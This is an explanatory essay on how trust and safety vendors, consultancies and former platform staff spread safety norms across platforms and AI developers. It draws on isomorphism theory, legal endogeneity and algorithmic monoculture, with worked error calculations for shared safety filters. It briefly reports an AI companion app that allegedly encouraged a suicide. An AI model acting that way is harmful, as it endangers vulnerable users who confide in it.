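# How trust and safety consultancies and vendors spread safety norms across the AI industry

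## Where trust and safety consultants and vendors came from

Trust and safety refers to the teams, rules and tools an online service uses to prevent and handle harm done by or to its users. The work includes writing rules on what people may post or sell, reviewing material that may break those rules, investigating fraud and child exploitation, answering police requests, and building the software for all of this. Companies do much of this work with their own staff, but they also use vendors and consultancies. Vendors are outside companies that sell moderation labour, software, testing or specialist knowledge, while consultancies are people or firms that sell advice on policy, team building or compliance. Since about 2018, many people who learned the trade at the large social media platforms have gone into these businesses, whose customers now include AI developers, the companies that train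 and offer general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Some of these suppliers work for many companies at once, including competitors, so they can quickly spread both safety norms and oversights. A safety norm is a shared expectation of what counts as harm and what a responsible company does about it.

Trust and safety has no single settled definition, as the Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) notes. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a textbook draft by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines abuse as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm, which offers one way to distinguish the field from security. When a user sends a threat over a social network, the threat is a trust and safety problem because the network is working as designed when it delivers the message. A hacker tricking the network's database into giving up private records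 is a security failure, because the system has done something its engineers never intended.

The same book follows a fictional case through a fictional company to illustrate how many trades the work draws on. A manager checking a sample of reviewed videos notices children dancing in similar places with the same phrases. An investigator links the accounts to a single phone and finds messages offering meetings with the children. A company lawyer reports the case to the national clearing house for child exploitation and to the FBI. The team then rewrites its enforcement guidelines and retunes its detector for fake accounts. Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, adds that in real companies this process often breaks down.

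### eBay and the name

The auction site eBay was a prominent early user of the phrase "trust and safety". Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, point to a 1999 press release announcing eBay's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easy access to escrow (a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive). In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team called "Rules, Trust and Safety", which was meant to spot fraud before any money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and the company, and "safety" meant keeping users safe. eBay needed both because its business depended on strangers sending each other money. Boyd's 2002 essay *In Community We Trust* used eBay as an example of how a website persuades millions of people that an unfamiliar place is safe.

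Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, used internal and public company documents to follow eBay from 1995 to 2007, as it grew from a start-up into a multinational with public shareholders. Pierre Omidyar, the founder, wanted a community whose users policed one another, while Meg Whitman, the chief executive, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" under central rules. In Guarna's account, trust and safety combined the two visions in a way that favoured central control. By presenting the company's vigilance as protection, eBay could control its users and still speak the language of community. The corporate pressure that came with going public pushed eBay in this direction.

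Guarna also describes eBay as a laboratory whose practices other major platforms later adopted. John Herrman of the New York Times had made a similar case in an earlier article. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) summarised it as calling eBay the model for the systems people now use to communicate. But one company's papers are better evidence for how eBay reached its own arrangement than for how other companies came to copy it, and there is also a rival chronology.

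Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023), in *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, place the shift to central control between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, before eBay began calling such work "trust and safety". On Usenet, the academic internet's discussion network, readers filtered out what they disliked and voted on new groups. Users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, had passed 44 petitions by 1996 that permanently changed how it worked. The commercial web replaced these practices with what Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci call the "customer service" model, in which professionals make the decisions and members have little say.

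Zuckerman built the moderation department of Tripod, an early host of free home pages, from 1995 to 1999. Its programmers came from self-governing communities, but they put the "abuse" team inside customer service. The article gives practical reasons: thousands of new users, investors who wanted proof that a small team could run the site, legal liability, and members who had nothing in common. Nobody had planned for child sexual abuse imagery either. When it appeared on Tripod, the FBI asked the company not to email it, so an employee periodically drove stacks of floppy disks 150 miles to the nearest field office.

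The two histories give different dates but the same motives. *Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance* (Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues, 2026) adds a third case, a chat service on the pre-web network CompuServe, where moderation was also a response to commercial and political pressure. eBay probably deserves credit for the name and the moral justification, but the practice of central control already existed.

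### Section 230 and the private rulebook

American law gave companies wide discretion over moderation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post on them and leaves them free to moderate, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history by TSPA, the field's professional association. Citron and Jurecic's *Platform Justice* reports that Senator Ron Wyden, who helped draft Section 230, has said the protection was meant to encourage companies to clean up the internet.

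The statute contained no instructions on how to do so. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, describes an argument by law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman that companies filled the gap with their own structures and rules. They learned by watching their peers and competitors, while users, journalists, politicians and advertisers pressed for changes. So companies were imitating one another well before there were many vendors to help them.

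Section 230 does not cover copyright or federal crimes, which include child sexual abuse imagery. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 led companies to set up formal procedures for handling copyright complaints. Nicole Wong, a lawyer who advised Craigslist and then joined Google, recalled that Google in its early days had no true moderation policies except on these two subjects (quoted in Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci). Europe was somewhat stricter. Its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 exempted hosts from liability only if they removed illegal material promptly once they knew of it. In some companies, the trust and safety team grew out of the legal department and still remains close to it.

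Within those legal limits, US platforms could largely set their own rules on harassment, hate speech and nudity. The people who set them were mostly in the United States, and the Atlantic Council concludes that the field's standards, practices and technology rest "overwhelmingly" on American values, which then governed communities elsewhere. A new company that adopts one of these rulebooks also adopts its assumptions about harm and rights.

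### How review work left the building

Writing the rules down also made the work easier to contract out, because another firm's staff could learn a set of rules with examples and a review screen more easily than a founder's personal judgement.

Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025) trace how these vendors emerged in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, drawing on interviews for an oral history of the field, Wright's research on vendors and Lazarus's career at large platforms. In the 2000s the largest services faced more posts, in more languages and countries, and later live video. They moved human review from their own staff to outsourcing contractors, which supply large numbers of workers to review content, label data or test models. They first had to turn each kind of decision into a routine, starting with spam and pornography. By the mid-2000s they had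 done the same for copyright violations and child sexual abuse imagery, and by the mid-2010s for terrorism and extremism.

The items on this list require different amounts of judgment. Spam can be recognised largely by its pattern, and a known abuse image by comparison with a stored copy, but whether a post glorifies a militant group or reports on one depends on language, place and intent. The contractors' workers still have to decide such questions quickly. According to Blackwell's summary of earlier research, a typical moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low pay, often in a poorer country, and has seconds to apply a complex policy that keeps changing.

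CompuServe had already paid outside contractors to run its forums, at rates that depended on how much traffic the forums drew. Social media companies used contractors on a new scale. By the mid-2010s, the biggest had hundreds of trust and safety employees and thousands of contractors, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026).

Nobody has a good count of the whole trust and safety workforce. The Trust and Safety Professional Association's *About Us* gives a figure of more than 100,000 professionals worldwide, including engineers, analysts and legal staff. *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Bernard, 2023) reports a conference attendee's estimate of about 100,000 first-level moderators at outsourcing contractors alone. That estimate is probably the right order of magnitude for the contractors, and the total must then be higher.

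### A field with a conference and no licence

Until 2018, trust and safety workers had few places to share what they had learned. Their employers treated moderation as confidential, and engineers who changed jobs rebuilt the same tool at each company, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*.

Eric Goldman's *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* describes how that began to change. In 2017 Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, read a draft bill on online sex trafficking and concluded that its drafters did not know how internet companies moderated content. He set out to get companies to describe their operations on the record. After ten months and more than 100 telephone calls, a dozen companies presented to an audience of over 200 in February 2018. The attendees were at least as interested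 in meeting one another as in the presentations. Goldman, Clara Tsao, who had worked on moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had spoken for Pinterest at the event, then built an association for practitioners. They launched it in 2020, with internet companies as founding sponsors and a sister foundation for education and research.

Jackson (2025) recalls in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* that two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit for people in similar jobs, in 2021, and that the professional association held its first TrustCon conference in 2022. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, whose members are companies, and the field's academic journal also date from 2021. More than 800 people came to the second TrustCon, three times as many as the first. Vendors sponsored it, staffed its exhibition and supplied many of its speakers. Citron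 and Waldman count over 2,000 members in the professional association, about one in fifty of the workforce it claims to speak for.

Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, think trust and safety is arguably not yet a profession. The work requires no formal education, training or licence. They interviewed 47 current or former practitioners, most of whom had been managers or directors at some point and nearly three quarters of whom had ten or more years of experience. The 27 who mentioned their studies had trained in political science, social work, psychology, computer science, law, the humanities or media. Many of the older practitioners had come to the job by accident. Shulruff and Menking do think the field is becoming more like a profession, now that there are university courses, industry glossaries and, since 2025, an international standard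 that uses the term "trust and safety".

Trust and safety has no licence, but its lack of a shared body of knowledge matters more. Stamos and colleagues observe that the field has no home discipline, as security has in computer science, and that new companies often meet problems that others first dealt with decades ago. Teams tend to start in an emergency, with whoever is available, and even founding members may have no relevant experience. Companies also have their staff sign non-disclosure agreements, which limit what they can share. A start-up hiring a head of trust and safety therefore has no standard qualification to look for, and the obvious substitute is a few years at a large platform. If it cannot afford someone with that experience, it can buy a product or advice from a company founded by people who have it.

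### Labour, then classifiers, then the whole workflow

The suppliers arrived in waves, each selling something more central to the client's operation than the last. The outsourcing contractors of the 2000s sold labour. They reviewed posts and labelled examples for training software, under rules the client had written.

In the mid-2010s, start-ups began to sell safety classifiers, models that judge whether text, an image or a request breaks a rule. Former employees of the largest platforms founded many of the start-ups and offered everyone else a version of what those platforms had built for themselves. The business was difficult because, according to Shulruff and colleagues, customers wanted classifiers tuned to their own rules and formats, custom models were expensive, and budgets were small. Most of the start-ups that survived became part of a platform or a later vendor.

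Such a sale could hurt the vendor's other customers. When Twitter bought Smyte, a maker of anti-abuse tools, it cut off Smyte's clients 30 minutes after announcing the deal. They had to find a replacement at once, and had few to choose from.

The third wave of companies began after 2018 and grew faster after 2021. These companies still sell classifiers, but their main product is a system for the client's whole team, with tools for writing and revising rules, a screen where moderators review content, dashboards for managers, and reports for regulators. New online safety laws and large language models both helped this wave grow. The laws required companies to document their decisions, and the models made it possible to state a rule in plain words instead of training a new classifier on thousands of examples.

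Bernard describes several of these companies as they stood in mid-2023. ActiveFence had started by gathering intelligence on abuse and now offered a full moderation system. It had recently raised $100 million, and its chief executive planned to buy smaller services. Former Meta employees had founded Cinder, and former Google employees had founded Trust Lab, whose customers included five of the ten largest platforms. The leading moderation-system companies were French, Israeli, British and American, and all had former employees of large platforms in senior posts. ActiveFence later bought Spectrum Labs, a classifier vendor. The company called the deal the largest merger the industry had seen, according to a newsletter reproduced in *LOG 87 Document Set* (2024), papers released by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

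The number of trust and safety companies depends on how they are defined. *Trust & Safety for Investors* (Bernard, 2024) reports that the consultancy Duco identified 222 companies, but only about 62 seemed to be software companies with trust and safety as their core business. The rest range from call-centre operators to firms for which trust and safety is a sideline.

Wright sorts what these firms sell into identification, tooling and expertise. Identification means using human reviewers or classifiers to decide whether particular items break a rule. Tooling is the software that supports those decisions, including case files and the menus a policy team uses to build a new rule. Expertise covers specialists in a single kind of abuse, such as terrorist material, and consultants who help a company set up a team or write its policies. Many vendors sell more than one of these. Tremau, a French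 company, offers a moderation system to medium-sized platforms and separate advice to larger ones, including three of the 17 very large platforms that the European Commission had designated by mid-2023.

Services differ in how much they leave to the client's judgement. A contractor's moderators work from the client's rulebook. A ready-made classifier applies someone else's definition of hate speech unless the client pays to change it, and a consultant may write the policy itself. Workflow software is harder to place, because a tool with no field for a certain kind of complaint makes that complaint difficult to record, whatever the policy allows. Shulruff and colleagues worry that switching vendors will become too costly and that a handful of companies will shape the work across the industry. Bernard finds it credible that vendors, much like security companies, learn from each client and pass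 the benefit to all of them, which can be true even of the vendors that Shulruff and colleagues worry about.

### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and immediately cut its workforce in half, including nearly a third of the trust and safety team, according to Blackwell. Meta, Google and Amazon made extensive cuts and froze hiring. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a study of careers for social workers in technology, notes that several companies dissolved or sharply reduced their AI ethics teams in the same period.

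People in the field disagree about the reason. The usual explanation is economic, a correction after the pandemic boom. Citron and Waldman emphasize new laws and the habits of the field itself, which they think is turning into a compliance function. Jackson thinks both explanations leave out politics, above all the campaign on the American right against what it called censorship. He also notes that companies able to spend enormous sums on AI were not short of money.

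The cuts made experienced people available for vendors to hire and left platforms with less capacity to build their own tools. The evidence for the first effect is mostly testimony. Practitioners in the oral history connected the layoffs with the rise of vendors, and one described former staff taking the big companies' ways of working elsewhere. An analysis of job postings between August 2021 and May 2023 fits their accounts, as it found that hiring shifted from large, established companies to newer ones. But people were already leaving for vendors and start-ups before the layoffs, and the leading workflow companies were founded during the hiring boom of 2017 to 2021.

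Vendors did gain customers, but fewer than one might guess. A platform that has just dismissed the staff who built its tools has a reason to subscribe to a vendor's tools, but it also has a smaller budget. Some vendors told Bernard in 2023 that new deals were taking longer to close, and a senior executive at TaskUs, a large outsourcing contractor, said that its moderation revenue had been flat for several years. TaskUs and other contractors were seeing growth in labelling data for machine learning models.

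### What AI developers needed

That labelling work brought outsourcing contractors into AI development before most people thought of chatbots as something to moderate. The trust and safety teams of the 2000s and 2010s dealt with what people did to one another through a service. In a conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, the company's own model, not another user, writes the replies, so Section 230, which protects a service from liability for other people's content, applies poorly, if at all.

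Much of the problem is still familiar. Someone who asks a model to draft a convincing scam or to produce sexual images of a child is using a working product as it was built to be used, which is the textbook meaning of abuse. The developer has to decide what to refuse, write that down precisely enough for people and classifiers to apply, review the doubtful cases, and close accounts, all of which trust and safety staff had been doing for two decades.

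Users may confide in a chatbot, and its reply may make things worse, a risk that is weaker on a message board. Jackson cites a suicide that an AI companion app allegedly encouraged, and a scandal over Meta's chatbots that involved minors and sexual content. A developer whose users include people in distress needs rules for when to change the model's behaviour and when to bring in a human. *Building and Governing AI Systems* counts such decisions among the ordinary duties of trust and safety, and compares them with the crisis protocols that social workers follow.

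Work on older platforms only partly prepared people to test AI models. Moderators mostly judge existing material, whereas a developer wants to know what a model might produce before anyone has asked for it. Developers usually find out through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. People who have spent years studying how scammers and extremists work are plausible candidates for the job. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) lists adversarial testing first among the specialised skills that suppliers now need, though PwC is a consultancy and stands to benefit if clients agree.

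AI developers also contribute to trust and safety on platforms. Blackwell names OpenAI and the vendors Hive and Spectrum Labs as AI companies that take part in governing platforms, and the newest moderation products depend on large language models of the kind AI developers make. An AI developer can therefore hire a vendor to test the same model that the vendor's moderation software runs on.

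## Why shared staff and suppliers could make companies alike

Two companies that buy from the same vendor may write similar rules and make similar mistakes. But companies that have never shared a supplier or an employee may do the same, because they obey the same laws, watch the same competitors and deal with the same scammers. To judge how much shared suppliers and staff contribute, one needs some idea of what effects each cause would have. Sociologists and legal scholars have theories of how organisations' rules and procedures converge, and computer scientists have worked out what happens to errors when many organisations rely on one algorithm.

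### Law, imitation and a common profession

Sociologists use the word isomorphism for the way organisations in one field grow alike. The standard account is DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000), a reprint of a 1983 article. They argued that once organisations have formed a recognisable field, managers acting rationally make them more alike by trying to change them. They described three ways this happens. Coercive isomorphism is pressure from those an organisation depends on, above all the state. Mimetic isomorphism is copying, which is most tempting when nobody is sure what works. Normative isomorphism comes from a profession, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

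One of the cases behind the theory was WNET, New York's public television station, as Harrison recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (2024). The Reagan administration had slashed the government funding on which WNET relied, so the station had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, and its consultants recommended a more top-down structure, which was supposed to make the station "seem modern" and left it looking like any other broadcaster. The theory hardly depends on whether the change also improved the station's programs. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because they spread "a few organizational models throughout the land".

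In trust and safety, the coercive channel is mainly law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, so they will all produce some kind of risk assessment whether or not they hire a consultant.

In the mimetic channel, companies copy their peers. *The Governors’ Advisors* (Metwally, 2022) gives the example of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist whom Apple, Spotify, YouTube and Facebook had hosted for years and then removed within hours of one another in 2018. Once Apple had acted, a company that kept Jones would have had more to explain than one that removed him, so the others had a reason to follow Apple without a vendor suggesting it.

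The normative channel is the profession that staff at different companies share. If one policy manager leaves Facebook for a vendor and a colleague leaves for an AI developer, they may write the same categories of hate speech into their new employers' rules.

Law, imitation and professional influence should each produce a different pattern of adoption. If law is responsible, companies subject to it should change at about the time it takes effect, and other companies should not. If companies are imitating each other, a practice should spread from a prominent company. If a profession is responsible, the practice should spread as companies hire its members, even to companies that have a different regulator and market from those where the practice began. Vendors make these patterns harder to tell apart, because a single vendor can sell compliance reports, advertise its famous customers and employ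 former platform staff.

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to become more alike where they depend on the same few sources of money or authority, where their goals are vague and their technology uncertain, and where the work has become a profession. AI developers fit the second condition very well. Nobody has settled what a chatbot should say to a user who mentions suicide, and a developer that has to decide by next month will probably look at what other developers do. They fit the third condition less well, because trust and safety work requires no licence. If experience at a large platform serves as the qualification instead, practitioners learn the platforms' habits as professional norms.

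The theory explains why organisations become alike, but offers little insight into whether they become better or worse. Imitation can spread good practices as easily as poor ones. Companies can also become alike because each independently discovers what works. For example, most large services check uploads against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known child abuse images, and the method's effectiveness explains its wide use at least as well as imitation does.

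### When a company's procedure becomes the legal standard

In the coercive channel, a legislature makes a rule and companies obey it. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes a loop in which companies also help decide what the rule means. Edelman called this legal endogeneity and studied it in American workplace civil rights law.

The law forbids discrimination at work but doesn't make clear what employers must do to comply. Lawyers and personnel managers interpret it for their employers and recommend visible measures, such as an anti-harassment policy or a grievance procedure. These measures spread from company to company, and managers come to equate having them with obeying the law. When an employee sues, the employer cites the policy in its defence. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, argues that these measures, which employers developed themselves, become symbols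 of compliance inside organisations and then shape what judges take compliance to be.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, describes companies' compliance practices as appearing to prohibit discrimination while doing little to change it. It also raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. That question matters here because a grievance procedure that employees trust and use is both a symbol of compliance and a remedy.

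*Let's Talk* (2019), a review that applies the book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that favour the loop: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Online safety law arguably meets all three. A "duty of care" towards users is ambiguous, regulators have no agreed measure of how much harm a platform has prevented, and consultants, auditors and vendors are paid to explain the rules. Citron and Waldman have applied the theory directly to trust and safety.

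If this theory is right, a supplier could affect companies that never hire it. Suppose one vendor prepares risk reports for half the industry, and the regulator, after reading dozens with the same headings, starts to expect them. A company with a better but unfamiliar method then has to work harder to show that it complies, and may give up and buy the usual report. But the theory is based on judges, who see one dispute at a time and often have little besides the parties' evidence. A regulator with its own technical staff and the power to demand data might be harder than a judge to satisfy with a policy document.

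### Experts in the background

Metwally was a policy and enforcement manager at YouTube, working on political extremism, counter-terrorism and graphic violence. Borrowing terms from David Kennedy's work on expertise and law, Metwally calls the platforms and their senior executives "foreground deciders", who take the public blame. Behind them are "people with projects", who influence decisions and can plausibly deny having made them. This second group includes paid research firms, advocacy groups, professional associations, rival platforms and the company's own staff. When Metwally's team at YouTube made unpopular decisions, nobody outside called for its members to answer for them.

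Vendors can influence a client's rules without anyone at the client deciding to change them. SITE, a private company that tracks terrorist groups, sells a database of extremist content that it advertises as "confirmed", but it explains little about how it confirms this content. If SITE's criteria are broader than the client's own rules, the client's moderators will start to see material that the rules do not clearly cover. They will make more mistakes and ask the policy team for clarification, and the team will revise the rules to cover the cases from the database. A ready-made classifier can have the same effect if the vendor trained it on material unlike the client's. Metwally gives the example of Two Hat, which told clients that its large and varied dataset would let them benefit from what Two Hat had learned on other networks.

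Outsiders can rarely see any of this. In 2021 Facebook published a recommendation on how to treat attacks on public figures and reported 79 "external engagements", but it listed only categories of people, such as free speech advocates, not names. Metwally thinks Facebook was more open than other large platforms. YouTube requires members of its Trusted Flagger programme, whose reports get priority review, to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Metwally wants companies to publish the names of the experts they consult, any payments, and the work the experts deliver.

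The secrecy makes the theory hard to test. A company's report could use "engagement" both for asking an expert to comment on a finished draft and for asking what the expert would write, which are very different. Metwally shows convincingly how experts could steer a platform's rules, but can't show how often they do. The paper also contains some evidence against expecting too much uniformity, since Metwally saw certain topics very differently from teammates with the same employer and job.

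Brenda Dvoskin, a legal scholar, objects to how experts justify their power, so disclosure would not satisfy her. *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023) examines proposals that platforms base their rules on international human rights law. The main body applying that law to platforms' rules is the Oversight Board, the panel of independent experts that Facebook created to review its decisions. In April 2021 the Board ruled on a video of two adults dressed as Black Pete, a character from Dutch folklore traditionally played in blackface. Facebook had removed the video under a ban on blackface caricatures. The Board said that human rights law would not let a state impose such a general ban, yet found that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities by adopting one. It distinguished "objective harm" from "subjective offense" and counted experts' reports as evidence of objective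 harm.

Dvoskin objects that the Board made a choice but presented it as a deduction. When experts admit to favouring some people's preferences over others', the losers can argue back, but a claim to be applying a neutral or universally agreed standard seems to leave them nothing to argue about. Experts then gain power at the public's expense, and do so in the public's name. In *Expertise and Participation in the Facebook Oversight Board* (2023), she proposes that the Board use its position to give civil society groups a larger part in drafting Facebook's rules, and defer to their judgement.

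Her argument is about human rights lawyers and applies to vendors only by extension, but a vendor that offers an "industry-standard" definition of extremism makes a similar claim to neutrality. A client that accepts the claim has little reason to ask who wrote the definition or to keep a different one, so a mistake in it could last a long time. Wider participation would help only if the right people took part, and Metwally points out that companies choose who sits on their advisory councils. For some harms, the claim that a definition reflects broad agreement is fairly sound. Hardly anyone disputes that platforms should remove child sexual abuse material, whereas "glorifying" terrorism means different things to different companies.

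### One algorithm, many firms

The effect on companies' errors is easier to calculate when they share software as well as ideas. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where a single disease can ruin everyone who planted the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan examined whether relying on the same algorithm could do harm even without a comparable shock.

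In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up on a list that contains some mistakes, whereas its own evaluators would have ranked the candidates independently. Similarly, a committee filling two posts may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up from its first list.

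If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will prefer its own evaluators for that fresh opinion. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm will no longer care which it uses. Both firms would still be better off at that level if neither used the algorithm, since a firm does better when a less accurate rival picks first and leaves good candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm will choose it whatever the other does, although together they will hire worse people than they would have with their own evaluators. The proof needs two assumptions about the errors in rankings, and Kleinberg and Raghavan give standard ranking models that satisfy them.

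*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on this loss for one kind of hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a related result that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when each chooses for itself. They are optimistic because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. This incentive is probably weaker in safety work. A chatbot company may win a few customers by answering questions that its rivals wrongly refuse, but it takes the blame alone if an answer does harm.

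Hedden and Raghavan also reply to the most common objection to monoculture, that it shuts some people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however many algorithms the employers use, though monoculture may change which ten. This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. They accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold, a person is more likely to find a job when the firms use different algorithms. They set this case aside for hiring because it amounts to assuming that different algorithms create more jobs.

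Hedden and Raghavan mostly defeat the objection for hiring, but they set aside the kind of case that safety filters belong to. When a chatbot refuses one person's question, that doesn't free up an answer for somebody else, and ten chatbots can all answer the same question. The objection therefore still has force for filters.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the meaning of monoculture to include systems that are merely similar because they share components, such as training data or an underlying model. They also proposed a way to measure the result, which this field can use as a homogenization ratio:

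**homogenization ratio = share of cases on which every system fails ÷ the product of the systems' separate failure rates**

The bottom half of the ratio is how often all the systems would fail together if their failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a higher ratio means that the systems tend to fail on the same cases. If two filters each refuse 5% of legitimate requests, by chance alone both would refuse the same 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). If both refuse the same 1%, the ratio is 4. If the filters are identical, both refuse the same 5% and the ratio is 20. Without the division, inaccurate systems would look more alike than accurate ones because they fail more often. In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, sharing training data generally raised the ratio, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects.

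### Ten filters

Suppose ten AI developers each have a filter that misses 10% of harmful requests, and someone tries the same harmful request on all ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that every filter catches it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the request gets past at least one filter about 65% of the time. If all ten developers use the same filter, they all miss the same requests, so the request gets through 10% of the time.

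Suppose each filter also has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. If the filters are independent, the chance that all ten block it is about one in ten trillion. If the companies share one filter, the chance is 5%, and a nurse whose question is blocked at one company can't get an answer from the others.

| Arrangement | Harmful request gets through somewhere | Legitimate request refused everywhere |
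|---|---|---|
| Ten independent filters (miss 10%, wrongly refuse 5%) | 65% | almost never |
| One shared filter, same error rates | 10% | 5% |
| One shared, more accurate filter (misses 5%, wrongly refuses 2%) | 5% | 2% |
| Ten filters with a fifth of their errors in common | 58% | 1% |

Sharing a filter changes how errors are spread across companies, but not the total number of errors if the error rates stay the same. A harmful request gets through at one company in ten on average, whether the companies share a filter or use separate ones. With the shared filter, 10% of harmful requests get through at all ten companies and the rest get through at none. This helps a lot against someone who needs to succeed only once, such as a person seeking instructions for making a poison, but on average it doesn't help against a spammer, who does more damage with every company reached.

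Independent filters annoy more legitimate users than a shared filter does. About 40% of legitimate requests will be wrongly refused at least once, compared with 5% under a shared filter. But nearly all of the people refused by independent filters can get an answer from another company.

A high homogenization ratio is therefore bad when the failures are wrongful refusals, but it can be good when they are missed abuse. When the ten companies move to a shared filter, the ratio for missed abuse rises from 1 to a billion, even though the persistent attacker is much worse off. The ratio also grows quickly with the number of systems. Identical filters with a 5% error rate have a ratio of 20 if there are two of them and about 500 billion if there are ten, so comparisons make sense only between groups of similar size and accuracy.

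A shared filter may well be more accurate, since the vendor can spend more on it than any one client could. Suppose it misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate ones. The risk of a wrongful refusal then falls from 5% to 2% for anyone who uses only one company. Someone willing to try two companies is still worse off than with independent filters, which would both refuse a legitimate request only 0.25% of the time. The shared filter could miss well over half of all harmful requests before a persistent attacker did better against it than against ten independent filters.

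Full independence is unrealistic, as Hedden and Raghavan point out about hiring, because human judges share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. In the last row of the table, a fifth of each filter's errors therefore fall on requests that all ten get wrong, and the rest are independent. The attacker's chance of success falls only slightly, from 65% under full independence to 58%, while the chance that all ten filters refuse a legitimate request rises from almost zero to 1%. Companies that have separate filters but copy one another's categories could end up in about this position, with little of the protection of a shared filter and a noticeable part of the harm.

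These calculations also assume a fairly passive attacker who tries only one wording of a request. If ten different wordings each have an independent 10% chance of getting past the shared filter, someone who tries them all again has a 65% chance of success, and a wording that works will then work at every company. Hedden and Raghavan mention the worry that monoculture gives attackers one big target. On the other hand, a vendor that sees the trick at one client can block it for all ten, while separate companies would have to tell one another about it. Whether sharing helps against determined abusers therefore depends a lot on how quickly the vendor fixes the filter.

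Companies could also share a filter that combines several others. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a hiring market of 1,000 candidates in which firms either shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, made separate estimates, or shared the average of those separate estimates. The shared average selected the best candidates. Separate estimates did almost as well, and the single estimate did worse. A combined safety filter would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds, although companies would still share the remaining ones. Someone would first have to build the separate filters, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

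### What would tell good practice from a shared blind spot

Rules, vendors or job titles shared by several companies don't show whether the companies have learned something or are all missing the same thing.

If less abuse succeeded or fewer legitimate users were refused at companies that adopted a supplier's method than at similar companies that did not, that would suggest the method is good practice. Both kinds of error need to be measured, because a filter can reduce one by increasing the other. Edelman's work is a reason not to treat policies, audits or training sessions as outcomes. The comparison is difficult even with good data, since a company may hire a consultant because it is already in trouble or already unusually careful.

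If systems at many companies fail the same people, that would suggest a shared blind spot, even if average accuracy has improved. Bommasani and colleagues compared sets of models with nearly identical error rates and found clear differences in how often every model in a set failed the same person. They also found more overlap for individuals than for racial groups, so checking only by group could miss some of it. However, some requests are hard for any filter and will produce overlap even without a common supplier. Comparing companies that share a supplier with companies that don't would help show how much the supplier contributes. A shared supplier may at least make the problem easier to trace, because an auditor has only one system to examine.

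The other sign of a blind spot is a practice that continues despite evidence against it. Hedden and Raghavan think failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their simulation, newcomers choose between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a run of bad luck can make everyone abandon the better option, and then no new results come in to correct the mistake. When Hedden and Raghavan split the newcomers into groups that could not see one another's results, the simulated society as a whole identified the better option more reliably.

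AI developers could make the same mistake with a way of answering people in distress. If one early trial goes badly and a consultant tells every client about it, nobody may try the method again, and the absence of further evidence will look like agreement. But a shared supplier can also speed up correction by changing a faulty category for all its clients in the same week. If companies drop a practice once contrary evidence exists, the network that spread it is also spreading corrections. DiMaggio, Powell and Edelman would instead predict that companies keep it because auditors expect it or competitors still have it. To find out which happens, a researcher would need dated versions of the rules and a record of who knew about the evidence and when, which are hard to get because of the confidentiality that Metwally describes.

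## What interviews and career histories show

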